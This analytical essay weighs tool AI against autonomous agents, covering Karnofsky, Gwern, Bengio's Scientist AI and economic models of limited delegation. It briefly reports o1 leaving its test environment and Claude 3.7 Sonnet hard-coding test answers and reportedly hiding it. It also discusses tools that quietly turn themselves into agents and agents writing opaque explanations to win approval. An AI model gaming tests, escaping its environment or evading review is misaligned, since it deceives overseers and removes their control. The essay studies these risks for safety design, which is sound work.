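Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept, change or ignore. In his scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person. He thought a programmer could nearly always replace the instruction to execute the action with an instruction to display it. For example, IBM's Watson played the quiz show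 *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as easily have listed its top answers with a score for each.

An early discussion, *Tools versus agents*, illustrates why this matters with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, whereas a tool would show both plans to a person, who would then choose.

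Karnofsky thought a tool, unlike a confined agent, would have no goals of its own, so it might misread a question but would have no reason to trick anyone. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody switched on an extremely powerful agent, even one with a goal that a hundred experts had checked. A tool could also help people test a proposed goal before they gave it to an agent.

He answered three objections. The first was that a tool must act in order to gather data. He replied that it could explain what data it needed and let people decide. They could stop reviewing some of these steps, field by field, once the steps had proved reliable. The second was that only an agent could improve itself. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. The third was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He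 replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That last answer defends his criticism of the Singularity Institute, but it doesn't rule out that agents would outcompete tools.

Companies now train leading models in a way that blurs Karnofsky's two steps. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* (June 2025) describes how developers give a model problems with checkable answers and reward it for the series of actions that produces a solution. A company can still remove such a model's tools and use it only for advice, which narrows its authority but doesn't undo the training. Karnofsky expected a tool to be honest because nothing in its instructions aimed at a result in the world. If training has rewarded a model for getting results, its advice might be slanted towards getting them even when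 it can't act.

### Why agents could win economically

The best-known reply to Karnofsky is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen. It makes two arguments, one about markets and one about intelligence.

The argument about markets is that people seldom want advice for its own sake. Drivers want to be driven to their destination, and directions are a substitute for that. An investor can't use even excellent advice about a share price if the opportunity lasts a few microseconds. A system that acts gives people the result they want, so they will choose it over one that only advises unless it is considerably worse.

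Human approval also takes time. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. The better the machine gets, the more its owner gains by removing the human. Suppose a machine takes 60 seconds to decide and a person takes another 60 to approve the decision. Dropping the approval doubles the speed. If a better machine needs only 6 seconds, dropping the approval makes the process 11 times as fast, and at 0.6 seconds, 101 times as fast.

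Human involvement does not necessarily improve the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People who rarely do a task themselves also lose the skill to check it. He thinks military drones are following a similar path, as a shortage of pilots and the pace of operations reduce human control to routine approval.

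These points are stronger objections to approval steps than to other limits on authority. A cap on the size of an order, for example, adds no delay. A reader of Gwern's argument who works in high-frequency trading described the industry's programs as some of the most autonomous in use, but said that firms tightly restrict which actions the programs can take. Competition there has removed people from individual decisions without giving the programs broad scope. Such restrictions have to work automatically because when a fast system fails, losses can mount before anyone understands the problem, as happened at Knight Capital, the trading firm Gwern cites.

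Gwern acknowledges that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once could slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. His forecast of what companies would try to build has held up well. TIME reports that OpenAI, Google and others were investing heavily in agents, aiming to create virtual employees able to do practically any human job.

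### Why acting could make a system more intelligent

Gwern considers his second argument more important. He claims that even someone who wants only good answers should prefer an agent, because being able to choose actions makes a system better at learning and reasoning. His short proof is that an agent can always decline to act and just answer questions, so it can do at least as well as a tool where actions don't help and better where they do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

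"Action" has a wide meaning here. Gwern sorts actions by how far they are from the core of the computation:

- choosing which parts of an input to examine closely, and how long to keep computing
- choosing how large a step to take at each stage of training
- choosing which examples to learn from
- choosing the design of the network itself
- carrying out experiments or other actions in an environment

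Choosing which examples to see can greatly reduce how many a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to find the cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 above which every item counts as positive. If it receives random examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to reach an error of ε, or about 1,000 for an error of one in a thousand. If it can choose, it asks about the middle of the scale, then about the middle of whichever half contains the cut-off, and so on. Each answer halves the range that could contain the cut-off, so about ten questions are enough. In general the number grows with log(1/ε). Choosing helps because a typical extra example adds little to what the learner already knows, and this also applies to real problems, though most are less tidy.

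Some knowledge may be almost impossible to get without acting. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the collection would never learn to grip. A system that can try its best guess, see what happens and try again can learn to. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

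But AlphaGo needed no authority outside the game to do this. Most of the actions on Gwern's list are similar, since a system can choose its own training examples without permission to send emails or spend money. The trader made the same objection, that picking training examples is very far from full autonomy. Experiments in the outside world are the exception. A system that learns chemistry from its own reactions needs either a laboratory or, as Karnofsky would prefer, people who run the reactions it suggests. Gwern therefore gives a good reason to train systems by letting them act, but a much weaker reason to give them broad authority afterwards. His short proof has the same gap, because it compares how well agents and tools perform but not how much harm each could do.

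Advice can also affect many people. Gwern points out that many drivers follow routes from Google Maps, which changes the traffic. The program has no authority over any car, but it affects whole cities, and it can make driving worse for everyone if each person takes the route that looks best for them alone. The more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

### Whether the intelligence comes from prediction

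The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between Karnofsky and Gwern. He thinks most of the intelligence in a large language model comes from training it to predict text, which involves no actions in the world. Developers then turn the predictor into a chatbot or an agent with a small amount of further training and instructions. He called the predictor an "intelligence forklift" and put its share of the computation at 99.9% for models such as GPT-3.5. He argued that a model can't take trillions of training steps if it must act and wait for a reward each time.

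Barak expects people to build agents, and he sees agents and tools as specialised for different jobs. He thinks the difficult reasoning can take place in a large predictor that has no goals. He doesn't think humans must approve everything, and he doesn't claim that tools alone are enough or could bring the same economic benefits.

One of Barak's critics agreed that training on prediction mostly produces intelligence without agency, but said the resulting system is very easy to turn into an agent. Another recalled that in 2020 it took only a few weeks for someone to connect a new language model to a command line and try to make it run by itself. If adding agency takes only a thin last layer, that layer is also easy to add. A large share of the computation also needn't mean a large share of the value, because a small part of a system can be essential to its use.

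Barak's estimate describes models from before developers began to reward long series of actions, so it may be badly out of date. TIME links that kind of training to a rise in scores on a test of real software problems, from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% in December. This favours Gwern's view, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from that of other changes developers made that year. Even so, the models of 2026 begin as predictors. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), today's most powerful systems first learn to imitate human text and then learn from rewards for answers that users approve.

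Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the second stage makes agents whether or not anyone asks for them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so they can't decide that a system will be a docile tool. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Another is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the value a test expected without solving the problem. Some users reported that it hid the cheating.

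In both cases, models found ways to succeed that nobody had requested. The cases don't show that either model had lasting goals, and both involve systems whose training rewarded success. The supplement's argument is therefore strongest against the plan of taking a leading model and calling it a tool, and weaker against a proposal to leave out that kind of training.

### When the best plan is to let the tool act

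In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has studied AI systems that only answer questions, describes a problem that could arise even without such training. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest thing its owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

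This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan could involve copying the tool's software into another system, or it could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect. It could also ensure that people keep consulting the tool and following its suggestions, in which case they act on its behalf.

One commenter objected that a tool is passive by default, and that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would be disobeying if it created an agent that kept going. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" does not restrict what the plan contains. The commenter replied that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when somebody asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Another critic said that Armstrong had not defined the point at which a tool becomes an agent, and that future tools would probably descend from generations of tools that had never turned themselves into agents. Armstrong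 agreed that the main question was how far his toy case generalises to the real world, and said that answering it would be a much longer project.

His argument does not show that a tool would escape. A person who sees "give me control" in a plan can refuse, so the danger is that the plan hides this step or that the person agrees to it. The second has been the usual case, since developers have built agents from language models without a machine suggesting it. One commenter foresaw this, asking how anyone would stop people from making a tool slightly more of an agent each time it seemed like a good idea.

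### Many narrow services

Three proposals are meant to keep the benefits of advanced AI without giving a general agent broad authority. Each limits a different part of the system.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single general agent. Each service performs a particular task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some develop new services. The collection could eventually do everything a general AI could, including AI research, without any one system pursuing a goal across all those tasks. Gwern summarizes Drexler as accepting the benefits of agency but still expecting narrow tools to win economically.

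This approach gives up the convenience of handing a whole project to one system. Someone has to divide the work, connect the services and check what passes between them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose own proposal comes next, endorses the idea but concedes that modular systems might take more engineering effort than one enormous network.

The main objection is that people can assemble an agent from services. One supporter of narrow AI compared it to specialised cells, which make up nearly all of the 30 trillion cells in a human body, while only about 200,000 stem cells keep a more general potential. But together, those specialised cells form an agent with its own goals. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that he assumes the importance of concerns about agents. The same post defends research on tools, arguing that almost any successful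 method for building safe AI could also help somebody build unsafe AI.

Developers sell general models that can each do many jobs, contrary to the expectation that the parts would be narrow. A company can still build something like Drexler's arrangement by giving copies of one general model different tasks and permissions. But each copy can do far more than its task requires, so safety depends on whether the permissions actually restrict what it does.

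### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes using law to prevent AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He argues that the worst risks arise where all three are present. Systems that lack at least one, which he calls Tool AI, would remain legal. His use of the term is broader than Karnofsky's, since it includes systems that act on their own in a narrow field.

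The proposal relies heavily on liability. A developer whose system combined all three properties would be responsible for any harm it caused, without proof of fault, and could share that responsibility with everyone else who helped build or provide it. Other systems would have a "safe harbour" from these rules.

| Kind of system | What it lacks | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Generality | Existing regulation, without the enhanced liability |
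| Limited personal assistant | High intelligence | Lower liability |
| Highly capable general system that only answers | Autonomy | Ordinary liability, based on fault |
| Game-playing program such as AlphaGo | Generality and autonomy | An even easier claim to the safe harbour |
| Full AGI | Nothing | Strict and shared liability, in some cases personal and criminal |

Aguirre would back this with limits on computation, starting at 10^27 basic arithmetic operations for everything that goes into a model's output and 10^20 per second for running it. He thinks governments could enforce the limits because only a few companies make the necessary chips. He admits that the limits would weaken as methods improve, citing a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If leading systems improved at that rate, the capped amount of computation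 would, after five years, be equivalent to about 100 times as much at the start.

He also wants autonomous tools to come with guarantees, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. People can already prove simple properties of short programs, for example that a human can shut them down. Extending such proofs to large AI systems is, in his words, a very ambitious program.

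In "Engineering the future", a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre claims that "we may lose surprisingly little" by waiting to build AGI. He argues that physicists don't need an AI physicist, because there are already human physicists who could do more with better tools. The one real drawback he acknowledges is that cures for diseases would take longer. He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can build AGI once it is safe and still enjoy the rewards, but can't undo a catastrophe.

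That comparison leaves out the people who would die of a disease while waiting and never get the rewards. Aguirre doesn't estimate how many there would be or how long the wait would last, so "surprisingly little" is a judgement without a measurement behind it. Waiting could still be justified despite a large loss if the catastrophe were bad enough and likely enough, but with a loss that large, it would not be true that Tool AI gives people almost everything they want.

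The other difficulty, which Aguirre concedes in a note, is that pushing hard on any of the three properties tends to raise the others. He writes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. The models of 2026 support this, because they are general and developers deliberately train them to act. If a system like that lacked autonomy under the safe harbour, it would be only because its use was restricted, and a customer or a thief could remove the restriction. Aguirre suggests training systems to be poor at planning or to avoid questions about what to do. Either would build the limit into the system's capabilities, but would make the system somewhat less useful.

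### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most technical of the three proposals comes from Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but has no goals. One part generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They propose using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build smarter AI more safely.

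Bengio told TIME that the supposed need for agents is a false choice. The claim in the 2025 proposal is narrower: many tasks that humans perform require agency, but generating hypotheses and designing good experiments do not. This contradicts Gwern because it implies that an AI could choose what to investigate by calculating which experiment would be most informative, without learning from rewards.

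*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* calls this an architectural bet, in which gains in capability are used to produce better explanations rather than open-ended agency. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to pursue it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system should work and why it should be safe.

The first stage changes how the system treats text. For example, when a company states that its product is safe, the system records only that the company said so and treats whether the product is safe as a separate question. This is meant to make the system explain human claims and goals instead of imitating them.

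Next, developers train a Predictor to estimate the probability of a statement y in a context x, given all the recorded evidence. This training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A question-answering system rewarded for accurate forecasts in use, for example, could learn to make events more predictable. This requirement excludes the reinforcement learning that developers use to train current models to act.

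Finally, ordinary code that people can inspect uses the predictions to decide whether to release an answer or take an action. It compares the predicted odds of harm with the odds if the system did nothing, and stops if the difference between their logarithms exceeds a threshold, α. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of harm at 1% if an agent deploys a software patch and 0.1% if it doesn't. The odds rise about tenfold, so the difference in natural logarithms is about 2.3. The code would block the patch at a threshold of 2 but allow it at 3. *AI Safety* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent proposes a patch and the Predictor forecasts its effects.

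The safety argument is that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among all possible Predictors, and the training does not favor them. As a rough analogy, if a disaster required 20 independent mistakes, each with a 1% chance, the probability of all 20 would be 10^−40. But if one shared cause could produce all 20, the probability might be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues prove their bound only under assumptions about the training and about how rare the dangerous patterns are, so its value depends on whether those assumptions hold in a real system.

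They exclude deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. They also give requirements for the first stage but no finished method for carrying it out. The guarantee covers only the Predictor, not an agent that uses it. The safety of such an agent depends on the surrounding code and on which harms people thought to ask about.

As a guardrail, the system would answer part of Gwern's economic argument, because a machine could check actions far faster than a person. It is also meant to address Yudkowsky's worry that a checking AI would conspire with the AI it checks, since a Predictor without goals would gain nothing from a deal. But Bengio said in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero started with about $30 million and just over a dozen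 researchers, and he hoped a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

That need for scale is the main practical objection. A Predictor trained without rewards would fall behind the agents it has to check if Gwern is right that acting makes systems more intelligent, but it might keep up if Barak is right about prediction. LawZero's mathematical argument can't settle this because it concerns how safe a Predictor would be, and whether a Predictor would perform competitively depends on separate assumptions. Comparing the two approaches would require a Predictor and an agent trained with similar resources.

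### Whether competitors would leave the systems bounded

Even if one of these designs could deliver most of the value of AI, a company might lose business by adopting it. Imagine two firms that each earn 10 if both limit their AI systems. If one firm removes the limits, it earns 15 and its rival earns 4. If both remove them, accidents and price competition leave each with 8. Each firm does better by removing the limits whatever the other does, so both end up with 8 instead of 10.

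A liability rule like Aguirre's could change the result. If removing the limits carried an expected cost of 6, a firm that removed them would earn 9 against a bounded rival, compared with 10 if it kept them, and 2 against an unbounded rival, compared with 4. Both firms would then keep the limits. But a foreign competitor outside the rule would still gain by removing them, which is why Aguirre also wants international agreements. The figures are invented, and if the unbounded firm had a smaller advantage, there would be no dilemma. Whether to expect competition to erode limits therefore depends on the answer to the value question, because firms have little reason to remove limits that cost them little.

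Developers evidently believe that agents are worth a great deal. Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports on an interview in which Bengio was more confident of a technical solution but acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing autonomous agents. He attributed this to the prospect of immediate profits and lower costs. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise attributes the effort to build agents to what users and investors want. Bengio no longer relies on a better design alone. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable systems.

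If people are going to build agents anyway, better tools might add to the danger. *llms as a planning overhang* suggests that language models which are harmless as advisers could give the first powerful agents ready-made planning ability. The paper considers the uncomfortable conclusion that people should speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools, so that influential agents arrive while there is less for them to exploit. This conclusion follows only if agents are inevitable, and it leaves out the help that good tools could give to people defending against agents.

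The training of the 2026 models is strong evidence of what developers think they can sell but weaker evidence about authority, because buyers can restrict a system that is able to act, as ExxonMobil and the trading firms do. Competition seems to have made it unlikely that leading models will be tools in Karnofsky's sense, with no training to get results. Customers still decide how much those models may do without approval, and their competitors' choices affect that decision only to the extent that the extra authority is profitable.

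## What formal models of limited delegation show

A company that lets an AI system act on its behalf delegates decisions to a system that may know more about the task and may have slightly different aims. Economists have studied this kind of delegation since the 1970s, mostly among managers and officials. They call the party that holds the authority the principal and the better-informed party the agent. Their models quantify how much benefit the principal loses by reducing the agent's authority, assuming the agent obeys any limits.

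### A cap on a biased agent's choices

The standard model comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. Suppose an AI purchasing agent decides how much to spend on a project. The right amount, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million dollars, and only the agent knows x. The company's loss is the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 million causes four times the loss of an error of 0.1 million. The agent always wants to spend b more than the right amount, and the company knows b. The company cannot pay the agent to behave better, so it can only choose which amounts to permit.

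A company that gives the agent no authority does best by always spending 1/2, which costs it 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. With full authority the agent spends x + b every time and the loss is b². Between these lies a cap, c. The agent spends x + b when that is below the cap and c when it isn't, so the expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3

where the first term covers the projects that the cap doesn't affect. Raising the cap slightly changes the loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. Putting that back into the formula gives an expected loss of b² − 4b³/3, for any bias up to 1/2.

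Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state the same condition more intuitively by saying that the cap should be the principal's best guess in the cases where it binds. Here it binds when x is above 1 − 2b, and those values average 1 − b. They credit Holmström with proving that a simple range with a cap is the best set of permissions in this setting. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that rules with a random element can't do better.

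| Arrangement | Expected loss, b = 0.1 | Expected loss, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full authority | 0.0100 | 0.1600 |
| Best cap (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.0087 | 0.0747 |
| Advice only, at its best | 0.0300 | 0.0800 |
| No use of the agent | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

A capped agent with a bias of 0.1 removes about 90% of the loss the company would suffer without the agent, and one with a bias of 0.4 removes about 10%. Giving the more biased agent full authority leads to nearly twice the loss of ignoring it. The best cap falls steadily from 1 to 1/2 as the bias grows, and when the cap reaches 1/2 the agent has no real choice left.

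By the same formula, an overcautious company that sets the cap δ below the best one adds bδ² + δ³/3 to its loss. For b = 0.1, lowering the cap from 0.9 to 0.8 adds only 0.0013, which leaves the agent exactly as useful as one with no cap. Lowering it to 0.5 adds 0.037. The trade-off is at the margin because Holmström assumes the spread-out case, in which every right answer is equally likely and no single answer is worth much more than its neighbours.

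The row for advice bears on the dispute about tool AI. Goltsman and colleagues consider a neutral go-between who hears the agent's report and recommends an amount, which the principal may ignore. The smallest possible loss is then b(1 − b)/3, which at b = 0.1 is about three and a half times the loss from a capped agent. For biases up to 1/8, a two-stage conversation without the go-between does equally well. A principal who keeps the final say will correct for the known bias, so the agent has a reason to exaggerate, and only vague messages remain believable. Even an agent with no cap does better than the best advice if its bias is below 1/4. These results depend on the adviser slanting its advice. The kind of tool Karnofsky had in mind would report x, and the company would lose nothing by keeping the decision.

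### Unknown bias and catastrophic losses

Nobody can directly measure an AI system's bias, b. If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the same derivation gives a best single cap of 1 minus the square root of the average of b², or 0.71. This is stricter than the 0.75 cap for an agent known to have the average bias, because the more biased agent causes disproportionately large losses. The expected loss is 0.047, compared with 0.042 if the company could find out which agent it had and set the cap accordingly.

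A company could also offer a menu of permissions and learn something from the agent's choice. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that this helps only if the principal's dislike of large errors is mild enough. In that case, the menu offers a choice between an ordinary capped range and a set that permits more extreme actions but forbids the ones in between. If the principal strongly dislikes large errors, the best policy is the same cap for every agent, however many agents there are and however their preferences vary. This presumably applies to someone worried mainly about disasters.

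The risk of catastrophe changes the answer more than uncertainty does. Suppose that permission to spend more than 0.7 also exposes the company to a disaster, perhaps because payments of that size attract criminals who can hijack the agent. The disaster has probability π and causes a loss of K, on a scale where the worst ordinary error causes a loss of 1. With b = 0.1, lowering the cap from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the ordinary loss by 1/150, so the company should lower it whenever the expected loss from disaster, πK, exceeds 1/150. If K is 1,000, any probability above one in 150,000 is enough. As πK rises, the best cap stays at 0.9 until πK reaches 1/150 and then drops straight to 0.7, where before it fell gradually.

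Where the danger begins also matters. If it begins at 0.2, a cap low enough to avoid it raises the ordinary loss by 0.163, about 25 times as much. For the same agent with the same bias, the trade-off can be small or large, depending on whether the dangerous permissions are also the most useful ones.

### Limits other than a ceiling

A cap is the best limit only under Holmström's assumptions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single permitted range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's, but may not be otherwise. The best limit also depends on which answers could be right. If the right amount to spend is either 0 or 1, the company can permit only those two amounts. An agent with a bias of 0.4 would like to spend 0.4 when the right amount is 0, but 0.4 is closer to 0 than to 1, so the agent chooses correctly every time and the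 loss falls from 0.075 to zero.

Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, solve the delegation problem for any finite number of possible right answers. The principal spaces the permitted decisions just far enough apart that the agent is not tempted to choose the next one up. A small increase in the agent's bias then usually moves all the permitted decisions upward and removes none, so more bias does not always mean less discretion. Their example is a judge who tells jurors not to compromise by convicting on a lesser charge when the evidence for a serious one is unclear.

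Their most surprising result is that, when the bias is moderate, a principal can do better with an agent that knows less. They note that this also holds in Holmström's version. With b = 0.2, an agent that knows x exactly leaves a loss of 0.029 under the best cap. An agent that can tell only whether x is above or below 1/2, and may spend only 0.25 or 0.75, chooses the right amount each time, and the loss is 0.021. If the better-informed agent has those same two options, the loss is 0.041, because it picks the higher amount whenever x is above 0.3. It uses its extra knowledge mostly to get its own way. Arbital's idea of a system that understands matter but not people follows a similar logic, although nobody knows how to remove exactly the right knowledge from a large model.

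In Holmström's model, the agent also gets its information without effort. If investigating takes effort, limiting the agent's options can make it pointless to investigate. Ball and Gao find that the principal may do best to remove the option the agent would choose without investigating, so that guessing is unattractive. They also find conditions in which a slightly biased agent is more useful than an unbiased one, because the principal can remove the option the biased agent would guess while keeping the one the principal would guess.

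### Approval by someone who cannot judge the proposal

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies an approval step directly. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. Some projects are bad enough that neither would choose a project at random. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and both dislike the effort.

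The principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth v to the agent. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average, so α measures how well the agent's choices suit the principal. In the same way the agent gets βv from the principal's favourite. Before the cost of effort, the payoffs are:

| | Principal keeps authority | Principal delegates |
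|---|---|---|
| To the principal | E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB | e·αB + (1 − e)·E·B |
| To the agent | E·βv + (1 − E)·e·v | e·v + (1 − e)·E·βv |

A principal who keeps authority and understands the projects picks the best one. A principal who doesn't understand them approves whatever the agent proposes, because that is worth αB on average and doing nothing is worth zero. If the principal never understands the projects (E = 0), the two columns are identical, and the approval step remains on paper but doesn't change the outcome. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they took no interest in it until they received the document.

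Authority also affects how hard the agent works. The agent gains less from investigating if the principal may overrule it, so its effort depends on (1 − E)v when the principal keeps authority and on (1 − βE)v when the principal delegates, which is always at least as large. In the table, B = 100, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, and the agent's costs make its effort 0.8(1 − E) when the principal keeps authority and 0.8(1 − βE) when the principal delegates. Aghion and Tirole let the principal choose E, but E is fixed here to make the effect easier to see. The last two columns show the results if the agent's effort stays at 0.8 whoever decides.

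| Chance that the principal understands (E) | Keeps authority | Delegates | Keeps authority, fixed effort | Delegates, fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 66 | 70 | 78 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 74 | 86 | 82 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 90 | 97 | 90 |

When the agent's effort responds to oversight, a little oversight gives the principal a lower return than none. The return is 72 with no oversight, falls at first as oversight (E) increases, and doesn't get back to 72 until E passes about 0.61. A principal who understands nearly everything should keep the decision rather than delegate it.

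This probably doesn't carry over to AI. Software doesn't obviously try less hard because a person may reject its work, although a company might spend less on building an agent if it expects to reject the agent's proposals. If effort is fixed, keeping authority is never worse than delegating it, and the gain is e·E·(1 − α)·B, or 8E in the example. That is at most 8 units out of 100, before subtracting the reviewer's time and the delay. Requiring approval is therefore most useful when reviewers understand the proposals and the system's choices suit them badly. It adds little when the system is well aligned, and nothing when the reviewer can't understand the proposal.

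A supervised agent may also have information that would make its proposals easier to evaluate. Aghion and Tirole show that the agent gains from sharing this information only if β is greater than e. In the row where E is 0.2, e is 0.64 and β is 0.5, so the agent does better to withhold it. An agent that already has authority would share the information, since the principal can no longer use it against the agent. An AI system trained to get proposals approved would therefore have a reason to write explanations that reviewers can't follow. The model doesn't show how strong this tendency would be.

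These calculations assume that the agent's proposals are good on average. Suppose instead that one proposal in a hundred costs the principal 10,000 and the others are worth 90 each. A principal who can't tell good proposals from bad ones now loses about 9 on average by approving everything and gets nothing by refusing everything. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if the agent can supply verifiable evidence, the principal can refuse any proposal that comes without proof that it isn't one of the disastrous ones. This brings the return back to about 71. The principal still can't tell whether a proposal is the best available, but doesn't need to. This partly answers Yudkowsky's claim that approval is useless for plans people couldn't have made, though it works only where somebody can specify the disaster in advance and prove that the proposal won't cause it.

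Aghion and Tirole also consider letting the agent act first and allowing the principal to reverse the decision later at a cost. If reversal costs 30, the principal will step in when a project has 100 at stake but not when it has 10. This preserves more of the agent's initiative than prior approval does and more control than full delegation, but it works only for actions that can be undone. Two other results show how approval steps weaken under conditions that fast systems working in large numbers create. A principal who supervises more agents examines each one less, and the sooner a project will lose its value, the more likely the principal is to approve it after a cursory look.

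### Limiting how hard a system searches

Another kind of limit leaves a system's permissions unchanged but restricts how far it may go in search of the best result. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the risk of leaving this search unlimited with a system that is told to win money on the stock market and does not account for whether it accidentally causes a crash.

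A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades a careful human trader might make. It ranks these trades by expected profit, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to how often the trader would have made it. *explained simply quantilizers* treats q as a setting that the operator adjusts to their risk tolerance, where a smaller q makes the system more effective and more dangerous.

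Discarding all actions outside the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any kind of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution. The design is attractive because nobody has to list or measure the possible harms.

Suppose one action would be decisive, ranks above all the others, and has probability p in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer chooses it with probability p/q, if q is at least p. An operator who wants that probability to be s must set q = p/s, which multiplies the bound on harm by s/p. The table uses s = 0.5. Its last column gives the highest risk of catastrophe in the trusted distribution that would still guarantee a risk below 1% for the quantilizer.

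| Base probability of the decisive act | Required q | Multiplier on the harm bound | Highest tolerable base risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

The trade-off is small for ordinary acts but severe for very rare ones. Operators could plausibly check the base risk in the middle row, since about 15,000 trials without a catastrophe would support a figure of 1 in 5,000 with 95% confidence. Supporting a figure of 1 in 50 million would take about 150 million such trials. Nobody has ever performed a pivotal act, so its probability under any distribution of normal human behaviour is tiny or zero, and if it is zero, no value of q will produce the act.

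These multipliers are upper limits, and the real increase in harm may be far smaller. Suppose one trusted action in 10,000 is harmful and q is 0.02. If the harmful actions are spread evenly through the ranking, the quantilizer's risk is 0.01%, the same as the trader's. If they are all very profitable and sit in the top 2%, the risk is 0.5%. This worst case is realistic, because a crash may be what makes an extreme trade profitable.

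Dividing a rare act into common steps helps with some harms. Suppose an act with a probability of one in a million consists of three steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100. To complete all three with a probability of one half, each step must succeed with a probability of about 0.79, which is 79 times its original probability. For harm that a single step can cause, the multiplier therefore falls from 500,000 to 79, but for harm that requires all three steps, it is still 500,000, because the three multipliers compound. People disagree over whether many modest contributions can provide protection, and the answer depends on whether the harm comes from individual steps or only from their combination.

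Making a system a quantilizer does not remove any of its permissions, such as access to a whole network. It makes extreme actions unlikely but still possible, whereas removing a permission makes an action impossible, however highly the system would rank it, as long as the restriction holds. An operator can combine the two by deleting forbidden actions from the trusted distribution before the rest are ranked. A quantilizer also reproduces any flaws in the behaviour it copies.

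### One agent's blast radius

Parisel's theory of least autonomy, published in July 2026, concerns permissions and, unlike Holmström's model, counts what an agent can affect through other agents. It defines an agent's blast radius as the largest span (the measure of organisational distance described earlier) between any two actions in the agent's effective autonomy. The security owner sets a limit that no agent's blast radius may exceed.

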